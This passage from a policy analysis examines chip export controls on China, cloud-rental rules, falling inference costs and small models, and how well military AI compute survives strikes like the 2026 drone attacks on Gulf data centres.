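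Output on that scale would not preserve China's share of the world's computing. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from 24 million H100-equivalents, it will reach about 62 million by mid-2027. To keep a 10% share, China would have to add 3.8 million in a year. At 60% of an H100 each, 300,000 Huawei chips would add 180,000. These production estimates are a year old and Huawei has brought out newer chips since, but it would have to add about twenty times as much computing to maintain China's share alone. By August 2026, James writes, homemade chips had cornered the Chinese market, but domestic makers can dominate a market without making very many chips when foreign ones are hard to get.

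Chinese companies also still have chips they bought before the bans. According to Heim, DeepSeek reportedly acquired 20,000 A100s, or roughly 6,300 H100-equivalents. Somala argues that old chips remain useful for inference long after they are too slow for training, so a ban on inference chips takes longer than the usual one to two years to have its full effect. He also thinks a chip one generation old may have 60 to 70% of the inference performance of a current one. That estimate could be right for separate servers but is far too high for agents on the newest linked racks.

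He makes a better point about where the chips are. During what Chinese commentators called the "Hundred Model War" of 2023, many firms bought chips to train their own models and then gave up. They left behind scattered clusters that are awkward for training, but being scattered hardly matters for inference.

### Renting what you can't buy

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules because no chip went to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese technology companies now lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, The Korea Times reports.

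BIS closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying listed chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s or H200s. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. ByteDance's 36,000 rented chips in Malaysia are at least 48 times the limit.

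Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. If a centre won't or can't supply that information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train or supply models for restricted companies, so those companies can't get round it by renting through a middleman. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as a user's next video.

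The limit is low for training but generous for inference. At DeepSeek's rates, 750 chips run about 31,000 chat copies, enough for more than three times the work of Maven's language models on their busiest day, with no allowance for busy hours or a larger model. BIS applies the limit to each data centre or group of "linked data centers". Training a large model requires linked sites, but a company running one could rent 700 chips at each of 20 separate sites, 14,000 in total. The sites could not share a workload, because BIS would then count them as one, so the company would lose some efficiency when one site was busy and another idle. BIS can also close such gaps by notifying particular companies that they need a licence.

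The legal basis for the cloud rules is uncertain. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale points out that BIS has now claimed much of that power anyway. Nvidia says it supports legislation to settle the matter.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $50,000 per chip, that is about 0.9 to 1.2 million chips, each doing more than twice the arithmetic of an H100. If the forecast is roughly right, the rules will affect about as much new computing as China had at home in mid-2026. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Many of those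 customers are American, so the rules could concentrate computing further even if Nvidia sells just as much.

### What the rules mean for other states

The same law affects states that Washington isn't trying to contain. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided countries into tiers and capped most countries' imports at about 50,000 H100s each by 2027, unless a buyer got special approval. That cap would have kept dozens of states below the 100,000 chips needed for large-volume tasks. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

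When Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule, it also dropped the rule's restriction on exporting model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American export policy therefore now relies on limiting chips, while companies and spies determine how far the weights spread.

BIS replaced it with a narrower restriction that requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Buyers owned by American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Malaysia's easiest way to get more chips is therefore to let Amazon or Microsoft own them, but its government would then have little control over them.

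### What a cloud provider can see and switch off

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) argued against a general ban on renting out controlled chips through the cloud. They wrote that once a chip has left the country, the exporter can't see who uses it or for what, and can't switch it off. A cloud provider keeps the chip and sells time on it. It can check a customer's identity, refuse customers by country, and end the service at any moment. For billing, it already records how much computing each customer uses.

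Heim and Egan proposed that providers verify the identity of large customers, as banks do, and deny large amounts of computing to blacklisted companies. For smaller customers, the government would collect regional totals every six months. Some customers might split their work among several providers to stay under the threshold, which Heim and Egan call structuring. Providers could catch this with a cryptographic method that lets them compare customer lists without revealing them. Heim and Egan warned that a blanket ban would push China to build its own chips and drive customers towards clouds in less regulated countries.

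Billing records show how much computing a customer uses but not what it is used for. A provider that sees 500 chips running all day can't tell from the bill whether they are translating novels or intercepted phone calls.

Heim and Egan also took their threshold for "large" from training: $10^{26}$ operations, the figure in a presidential order of 2023. A customer renting 750 H100s, each performing about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak, would take

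$$\frac{10^{26}}{750 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or more than four years, to reach it. All that time the customer could be running tens of thousands of copies. The 2026 rule does better on this point because it counts chips in use rather than the total work done. Heim and Egan saw the risk too, and wanted to watch smaller users partly in case China rented computing for small jobs to free its own chips for training.

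A military would be unwise to run its targeting on rented foreign chips, because the provider could cut it off on the first day of a war and might be able to read its data. Rented chips matter more in the years before a war, when a country can use them for research, translation and training. Sending civilian computing work abroad also frees capacity on chips at home.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

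A government can lose access to a model even when the supplier is in its own country. The Pentagon began replacing Claude in early 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the military could use it.

Anthropic didn't switch anything off, and the United States had other models to turn to, so the dispute harmed the country far less than it would have harmed an ally that rented everything from one American company. The United States could also use the law to compel a domestic company, which a foreign customer couldn't do. But even with the most chips in the world, it spent part of a war replacing a model because it and the supplier disagreed about the terms. A state that runs Kimi K2.5 on eight of its own chips avoids this risk because it has no such contract.

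### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

Several Chinese AI companies have said they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on high-end chips. In February 2025, as use of its R1 model surged, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers and blamed a shortage of server capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, but that November Tencent told investors that the supply of AI chips was limiting its cloud business because it served its own products first. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that most of his team's computing went to serving customers, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research.

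These accounts fit Heim's expectation that the controls would hurt deployment before they stopped anyone from training a good model. The people giving them also have a reason to blame a shortage, because it excuses a slow service or a weaker model. DeepSeek served its users that February with about 1,800 H800s on average, although it reportedly also had 20,000 A100s. Part of its shortage may have come from keeping chips for research.

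The licence applications suggest that China is short of chips. Sellers asked to ship 3.4 million chips there in six months, which is more than most estimates of the country's total AI computing. Some buyers may have asked for more than they needed in the hope of getting half. But Beijing has left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests that it does not fear a severe shortage.

The shortage appears to be commercial. Companies serving hundreds of millions of people ran short, but that doesn't mean the army did. The Chinese state could give its forces first claim on chips, and 1% of the country's inference capacity would cover 70 times Maven's daily peak.

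### Do the controls work?

Heim argues that export controls can limit how much AI a country runs, but can't deny it particular capabilities for long because those get cheaper every year. A country with a tenth of the chips, he told ChinaTalk, might serve one million users instead of ten million. It would also have fewer AI agents doing research and less revenue to buy the next chips. He expected smuggling to continue but thought large numbers of chips would be much harder to smuggle.

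Somala thinks the controls don't achieve their aim because they allow exports of chips that are good at inference. He adds that Chinese developers run models so efficiently that a 30-fold advantage would more than make up for a 15-fold shortage of hardware. This holds only if American companies don't adopt the same methods, but DeepSeek publishes many of its own. Somala recommends tighter controls, starting with the H20, so he and Heim disagree mostly about how much the rules had achieved by the time they wrote.

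Opponents argue that restrictions create the competitor they are meant to hold back, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which then earns the money and experience to improve its chips. Huang repeated this argument in his testimony, and The Business Times, whose commentary otherwise favours the critics of chip sales, calls it the strongest argument against the critics' position.

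In 2026 Washington offered China the H200, but Beijing kept most of them out to protect its own industry. China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET. More sales would probably not have kept China dependent on Nvidia, which counts against the argument for selling. However, the bans since 2022 are probably a large part of why Beijing wants independence so badly, and there is no way to know what it would have done without them.

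For now, the controls and Beijing's import policy both leave China with fewer chips than its companies would buy, and both send more money to Huawei. If Huawei and CXMT can raise their output of chips and memory twentyfold, the controls will have delayed China by a few years. If memory stays scarce, China's share of the world's computing will probably keep shrinking, but its armed forces will still have more chips than any military is known to have used.

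## Do smaller and cheaper models remove the limit?

Export controls limit how many chips a state can get, but better models and software keep reducing the number of chips that a given job needs. If that number falls fast enough, a state with a few thousand chips could, in a year or two, run a model as good as today's best on a scale that only compute-rich states can manage now. The shortage of chips would then only delay its large-scale use of each new model.

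How far smaller and cheaper models remove the limit depends on how fast running costs fall and on whether last year's model is still good enough for the job. Researchers agree that costs have fallen, but their estimates of the yearly rate range from less than twofold to 900-fold.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the yearly falls ranged from ninefold to 900-fold, with a median of about 50-fold. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would continue.

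Price per token can mislead when newer models use more tokens. If a reasoning model costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens, the job costs half as much as before. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens used on a whole benchmark. They covered science questions, competition mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. For the models that offered the best value when they appeared, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. For all models together, it fell about half as fast. The programming result is much less certain than the others because it rests on only 19 models.

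In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing tasks with the cheapest combination of model and settings was falling 13-fold a year. This measure is therefore closer to MIT's than to Epoch AI's own earlier one.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu used scores on 64 benchmarks to place hundreds of models on a single capability scale, then compared this scale with 21,024 posted prices. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scale give annual declines of 29% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

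Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. The estimated price rises or falls depending on which months the index covers, and none of the results is distinguishable from no change. This is mainly because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier version's claim about this trend.

Much of the disagreement comes from which buyers each estimate covers. Epoch AI and the MIT group track prices for a buyer who wants a certain score and will switch to any model that reaches it cheaply. Zhu's main index covers the whole market, including people who keep paying for older or more expensive models. This can't be the full explanation, because even the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability fell in price by only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's data. The choice of models also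 matters a great deal. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, Zhu's method gives a sevenfold yearly fall in price, or more than 20-fold after weighting the models by usage.

How fast prices fall also depends on the level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models that scored highest on the science questions, but 1.7-fold among those that scored lowest. Abilities that only the best models have tend to get cheaper quickly, while older ones are already cheap. The faster rates are therefore probably more relevant to a state waiting to run last year's best model. But prices fall in steps when a new model comes out, so a planner can't count on a drop in any particular year.

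The estimates in this debate are based on prices, not direct measurements of chip use. Prices can fall because sellers take less profit or buy newer hardware, and neither helps a military that runs an open-weight model on chips it already owns. Gundlach and colleagues come closest to estimating the gains such a military would see. They looked only at open-weight models, which sell near cost because many companies can host them, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining improvement, from better models and software, was about threefold a year.

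### What cheaper models lose

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the distilled models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The memory figures in the table are calculated from parameter counts.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
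|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion version would fit on the 16 GB module that Ukrainian intelligence found in a Russian missile, and it loses about ten points on AIME. The smallest version still does well on the easier mathematics test, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. This suggests a small model will be better at working through a document it has been given than at recalling facts about an enemy's equipment.

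The distilled 32-billion-parameter model saves less computing than its size suggests. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the two models read nearly the same amount of data per token. The distilled model's advantage is that it runs on a single chip, while DeepSeek spread R1 over at least 176.

Distilling a model takes little computing. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough, according to Epoch AI, and one node in DeepSeek's chat service, running at the average rate, would produce them in less than six days. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut computing needs severalfold, but would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad set of abilities as its teacher. The savings can be much bigger for someone who needs only one narrow ability, such as an army that wants a model only to classify radio intercepts.

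Quantisation to four bits loses little accuracy, but further quantisation can't keep shrinking models year after year, because a four-bit weight can shrink at most fourfold more, to one bit. Nvidia already runs R1 at four bits, so most of this gain has been made.

The mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of a model's weights for each token, cuts the data R1 reads per token 18-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that it gave the best value among open-weight models at medium and high levels of performance. Models that use all their weights for every token were cheaper at the lowest levels, but none scored much above 60% on GPQA. The group suggests that each of the design's sub-networks must be above a certain size to be useful, and that sending tokens to the right one adds overhead that matters more for small systems. It doesn't claim that the design causes the difference, because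 models that use it also tend to be newer.

The design helps large operators more than small ones, because its full benefit requires spreading the weights over many linked chips and serving many users at once. A state with one or two servers might do better with a distilled model, despite its weaker scores.

### What models under 30 billion parameters can do

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines how much harm someone could do with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at RAND, first compiled the average scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That is a middling score, since the best model averaged 52%. Many people also suspect developers of tuning models to do well on such tests.

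Puri then estimated the computing needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfake campaigns, basing each estimate on a real case, such as the automated accounts that posted about Brexit. Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured what a V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip, needed to generate each kind. A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra, a chip for desktop computers, could handle most of the campaigns. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimate for every campaign, and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Neither chip was under US export controls.

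This is plausible for text. The Brexit campaign had about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts are five million tokens, which one H800 could generate in about 45 minutes at DeepSeek's rates.

The simulations show that the hardware is sufficient but not that the campaigns would work. Puri relies on other people's experiments to argue that they would. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces and fake voices only about 60% of the time. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models this small can carry out whole campaigns, but expects that they will soon be able to if they can't already.

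An intelligence service could therefore run propaganda or phishing with almost no data-centre chips, and a rival's huge stock of chips wouldn't stop it. Puri accepts that scale matters more for mass surveillance and drone swarms, and that limits on computing would reduce the harm there. That is right about surveillance with large models but doubtful about drones, which mostly carry their own small computers.

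### How far behind are open-weight models?

A state that can't steal a frontier model has to wait for a comparable one it can download. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the lag between open and closed models at four months in May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to eight months in late 2025. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, so even a state with no data centre isn't many years behind.

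A four-month lag can still matter. Redwood Research points out that the length of task the best models can complete has been doubling every few months. On that trend, an open model four months behind would manage tasks perhaps half as long. The lag is also an average over many benchmarks, and could be longer for hacking or other skills that companies have reason to hold back. Companies could also stop the lag from shrinking by keeping their strongest models away from anyone who might distil them.

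The supply of open models depends on a few companies continuing to publish them. According to Epoch AI, Meta argued for open release in 2024, moved towards closed models, and then reportedly planned to open some versions. Alibaba has shown signs of releasing fewer. If all these companies stopped, a state could keep the models it had already downloaded, but it would fall further behind with each new generation.

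Once a state has downloaded a model, the wait for thousands of copies depends on how quickly the number of chips per copy falls.

### One task over two years

In late 2026, a state would need about 19,000 B300s to guard each of 10,000 networks with a busy agent as capable as Kimi K3. The table shows how many it would need if the number of chips required fell as fast as each published measure of cost. The last column gives the time until 1,000 chips, which several dozen states have or could buy, would be enough.

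| Yearly fall | What the rate measures | Chips in one year | Chips in two years | 1,000 chips are enough after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | price per token of matching a given score, median | 380 | 8 | 9 months |
| 13-fold | cost per task by the cheapest route | 1,500 | 110 | 14 months |
| 10-fold | cost of a benchmark score, faster estimate | 1,900 | 190 | 15 months |
| 5-fold | cost of a benchmark score, slower estimate | 3,800 | 760 | 22 months |
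| 3-fold | better models and software only | 6,300 | 2,100 | 2.7 years |
| 1.7-fold | price per token at constant capability, whole market | 11,400 | 6,900 | almost 6 years |

The top row can't be right for chips of the same kind, because each B300 would have to run 1,250 agents after two years. If each agent works with 88,000 tokens, the chip would have to hold 110 million tokens of cache. Eight B300s together can hold about 43 million for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a smaller model, so one chip would need roughly 20 times the cache space it has. A fall that steep would have to come mainly from agents that read less, a much smaller model with a more compact cache, or new hardware.

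The threefold rate is the most defensible for a state that keeps its existing chips. A state that can buy Nvidia's newest racks each year would do better, since a GB300 runs many times more agents than an H200. A state under export controls has to use older chips, though some of them, like the H20, generate text faster than their official rating suggests.

A state can also immediately cut the number of chips it needs by accepting a weaker model. The same 10,000 agents need only about 1,600 B300s with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A state with 2,000 chips could therefore guard all its networks with the weaker model now or wait two years to guard them with K3. On Zhu's figures the wait would be more than four years, and it would be longer still if prices again didn't fall, as in the first half of 2026.

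### Cheaper computing helps the largest owners too

The main reply to the objection comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). The paper is about training, where costs have also dropped steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such progress lets more people afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), but it also gives everyone more performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). Those who spend the most therefore stay ahead and are the first to discover new abilities.

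The same reasoning applies to running models. Let state A have $C_A$ chips and state B have $C_B$, let one copy take $c$ chips, and let efficiency improve by a factor $g$. Then

$$\frac{\text{copies}_A}{\text{copies}_B} = \frac{g\,C_A/c}{g\,C_B/c} = \frac{C_A}{C_B}.$$

The improvement cancels out of the ratio between the two states, so a state with a hundred times the chips can still run a hundred times as many copies. But if the job takes a fixed number of copies $N$, state B can do it once $g\,C_B/c \ge N$, however many copies state A has.

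With Kimi K3, a state with 1,000 B300s can run about 520 busy agents, and a state with 100,000 can run 52,000. A tenfold gain in efficiency would raise those numbers to 5,200 and 520,000. If the smaller state has 5,000 networks to protect, it could then assign an agent to all of them instead of about a tenth. The larger state could still send a hundred agents against each of its rival's defenders, so whether the gain makes the smaller state safer depends on what the larger state's extra agents can do.

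Pilz and colleagues describe fields in which only relative strength counts, such as trading, where the trader with a slightly faster computer takes the profit. Much of war is like this. A network's defender has to keep up with current attackers, and last year's model may miss an attack that this year's model devised. In such contests their reply succeeds, because falling costs help both sides and the gap remains.

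Even then, the gap may be worth less than its size suggests. In the UK institute's hacking tests, each doubling of the computing budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive a similar pattern mathematically, with accuracy rising in proportion to the logarithm of computing. If $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase, A's advantage is

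$$b\,\log_{10}(gC_A) - b\,\log_{10}(gC_B) = b\,\log_{10}\frac{C_A}{C_B}.$$

Efficiency cancels out again, so in the institute's example the advantage of about 18 points from a tenfold budget would stay the same from year to year. This holds until success rates approach 100%, when the side that is ahead has no room left to improve and cheaper computing helps only the side that is behind.

Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Their example is reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and more computing has hardly helped since. Their reply fails for military jobs that have such a ceiling. Translating a routine phone call, summarising a report or recognising a truck in a clear photograph requires a certain quality, and a model better than that adds little. Small states reach that quality at most a few years after large ones, and they have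 already reached it for recognising objects.

An enemy can sometimes make a model's task harder. Recognising a truck is a solved problem until the other side starts using decoys and new camouflage, and then the recognition model has to improve as fast as the disguises. Translation doesn't get harder in this way unless the people being recorded change how they talk. So the same kind of software may reach a limit in one use and never reach it in another.

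Pilz and colleagues think that leaders can keep an advantage even near a performance ceiling by running more or faster copies of a model to defend against weaker opponents. But they note that some technologies favour the attacker so strongly that extra defence doesn't help enough. For example, if one undiscovered flaw lets an intruder in, a defender with 520,000 agents is safer than one with 5,200 only if the extra agents find flaws that the first 5,200 missed.

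Pilz and colleagues' model is conceptual, and they don't test it against data. It assumes that everyone uses only the models they train themselves, which is no longer true now that open-weight models are available. A state can download K3 without paying to train it, so the leader's advantage in quality shrinks to a few months, but its advantage in the number of copies it can run stays as large as before. The model also assumes that each party's spending stays constant, which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge understates the leader's advantage. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much.

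Companies seem to be using up the savings as fast as they appear. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose three- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. About half of the progress on the science questions went along with higher spending per question. Redwood Research attributes the rising bills to the longer tasks that models now complete, at roughly 3% of what a person would charge. According to Epoch AI, total demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare this to coal in the 19th century, when more efficient use led people to burn more of it.

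Falling prices therefore greatly help a state that will accept an older model, but not one that insists on the newest. Even with an older model, a state may have to wait for prices to fall far enough. At the threefold rate, a state with 2,100 chips could put a K3-class agent on each of its 10,000 networks at the end of 2028. If it had to fight at the end of 2027, it would need 6,300 chips or have to leave two thirds of the networks to weaker tools.

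## Could a military keep its AI running under attack?

Chips are useful in war only while they have power and a connection to the troops who need them. In March 2026 Iranian drones cut power and connections at several commercial data centres in the Gulf, and six months later those sites were still mostly offline. A military that copies its models and databases to many sites beforehand can keep its AI running through worse damage, if the remaining sites have enough spare chips.

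### The strikes in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud business groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones. The zones have separate buildings but lie within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). If one zone fails, the others should take over its work.

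On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, one of the three Amazon Web Services (AWS) zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) failed. AWS (2026) reported that objects had struck the data centre and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off all power, including the generators. The region's main storage service kept working because it was designed to survive the loss of one zone. About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone and a zone in Bahrain lost power. Storage in the UAE then began to fail, and customers couldn't start new servers there, even in the third zone, which was still running normally.

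AWS later confirmed that drones had hit two UAE facilities directly and that a near miss had damaged one in Bahrain. Its estimates of the repair time kept growing.

| Date (2026) | AWS's estimate of recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 March | several hours |
| 2 March | at least a day |
| 30 April | several months |
| 15 September | never, for data held only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain |

A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). In mid-November, AWS's status page still listed both regions as disrupted.

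On 2 March AWS advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, and by September it said most had done so. Banking apps and company systems in the Gulf had gone down in the meantime, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. The UAE normally requires domestic companies to keep their data in the country, but it let some move it abroad.

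Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). There is no public evidence that the strikes slowed American forces, who kept bombing Iran for five more weeks. The sites were general cloud data centres. AWS's list of disrupted services includes Bedrock, which customers use to run language models, but gives no count of AI chips. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, cited the strikes when he asked Congress to give the military its own data centres, but he did not claim that his department had lost any computing.

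The attack was cheap compared with what it could have destroyed. Hindustan Times puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so a 100-megawatt centre costs at least $5 billion. If an attacker had to launch 100 drones at $20,000 each to get one through, it would spend $2 million. One drone wouldn't destroy the whole centre, but in the UAE the fire crews and their water added to the damage.

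### Moving inference to another site

Amazon's customers permanently lost data that existed in only one place. A military can avoid this with a model's weights by keeping a copy at every site that has chips, because the weights are the same file everywhere and take up about 560 GB for Kimi K2.5 at 4 bits. When a site fails, the sessions running there lose their working memory, but another server can rebuild it by rereading the text. The military's own databases are harder to protect because they change every minute. A surviving model would be of little use to Maven's users if it couldn't reach current reports and maps.

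The surviving sites also need spare capacity. After the first UAE zone failed, customers rushed to the other two, and AWS warned of delays and suggested trying other types of server. Suppose a military keeps its chips 82% busy, as in the earlier estimates, and then loses half of them. The remaining chips could do at most 61% of the work (50/82). Commanders would have to drop the rest or take chips from civilian users.

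Distance is a small problem by comparison. Light in an optical fibre travels 5,000 kilometres and back in about 50 milliseconds, roughly the time a chat model takes to write one token. An officer in the Gulf would barely notice the delay in a reply from Europe, as long as the link kept working.

### Power, links and software

A data centre needs a steady supply of electricity, and substations are easier to damage than a hardened building. Generators can replace the grid for as long as fuel arrives. At about 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site burns some 650,000 litres a day, or about 20 road tankers. A 1-megawatt site burns about 6,500 litres a day, so one tanker could supply it for several days.

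Text needs very little bandwidth. If a token takes four bytes, the 20 billion tokens that Maven's users went through on their busiest day average 7.4 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections carry. A few satellite links could handle that even after an enemy had cut the cables. A thousand drone video feeds at 3 megabits per second each need 3 gigabits per second, 400 times as much as the text. Jamming is therefore a stronger reason to put chips near the front for analyzing video than for staff work. Drones with recognition chips on board avoid the problem altogether.

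Software can fail at many sites at once. In the UAE, an undamaged zone couldn't start new servers because its control systems depended on the damaged zones. In November 2026 AWS reported that a fault in its own systems had disrupted new servers in one Tokyo zone for nearly six hours, but not those already running. A hacker could exploit such a weakness to cause the same trouble. An insider could also tamper with the weights before the military distributes them, leaving every site with the same faulty model. Operators can guard against later tampering by comparing each copy's digital fingerprint with the original's, but that doesn't help if someone altered the original.

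So dispersal protects well against bombs but poorly against a flaw that all the sites share. Suppose an enemy destroys each site with probability $p$. If the attacks are independent, the chance of losing all $n$ sites is

$$p^n.$$

If each site has an independent 50% chance of being disabled ($p = 0.5$), a military with one site would lose everything half the time, while one with ten sites would have about a 0.1% chance of losing everything. Both would still lose half their chips on average, unless the smaller sites are also harder to find. If one software flaw can disable all ten sites, their losses aren't independent, and the chance of losing everything is at least as high as the chance that the enemy exploits the flaw.

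### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states could deter one another by threatening each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also advise building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

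The proposed sabotage suits training because a large training run is a conspicuous target. It usually occupies a single campus for months, and satellites can see the campus. Because the racks work in step, a fault in a few of them can halt the run until engineers restart it from a saved copy. Delaying the run by six months would be a substantial gain for the saboteur.

Dispersed inference lacks these weak points. An enemy that destroys one of eight sites removes about an eighth of the copies, and the rest keep running. There is also no obvious moment to attack, because the state already has the finished model and a rival watching a data centre from space can't tell whether its chips are running a shopping site or planning air strikes. To stop the work, the rival would have to keep finding and hitting sites, which amounts to fighting a war.

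The threat could still work against the inference used to run AI systems that do AI research with little human help, which Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about. Such research would take a huge number of copies and large clusters for experiments. Attacking those clusters would slow the research even if the copies were scattered.

The Iranian strikes are weak evidence either way. They show that a state with far fewer chips can reach its enemy's data centres and is willing to hit them, at least when they are in a neighbouring country. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and its targets weren't AI projects of the kind the proposal concerns. The strikes may have deterred investors. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI had not signed a lease at the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi more than six months later, though the war may not be the only reason.

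The Emirates are considering spreading that campus across the country, putting some sites underground and installing drone and missile interceptors, according to a Reuters report cited in BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. These measures would make the chips harder to destroy but would also raise costs.

### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's answer is a network of its own data centres called the AI Arsenal. Stanley described three tiers to Congress in May 2026. The table adds how many chips each tier could hold, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2.17 kilowatts per B200, including cooling.

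| Tier | Power | Chips | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National centres | 100 megawatts or more | 46,000 or more | training the largest models on classified data |
| Regional centres | 10 megawatts or more | 4,600 or more | adapting models to a region's equipment and dialects |
| Movable units | up to 1 megawatt | up to 460 | analysing video, sensor data and intercepts near the front |

Stanley spoke of all three tiers in the future tense. The national centres are to be built beside power plants that the armed services plan to build on their bases, which would make the centres less dependent on the public grid. For now, the Pentagon uses companies' existing capacity, which gets it chips years sooner but in the kind of commercial building that burned in the UAE. In May, the Pentagon was already installing small "edge nodes", which connect units in the Middle East to Maven. Stanley said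 four more data nodes would follow within weeks.

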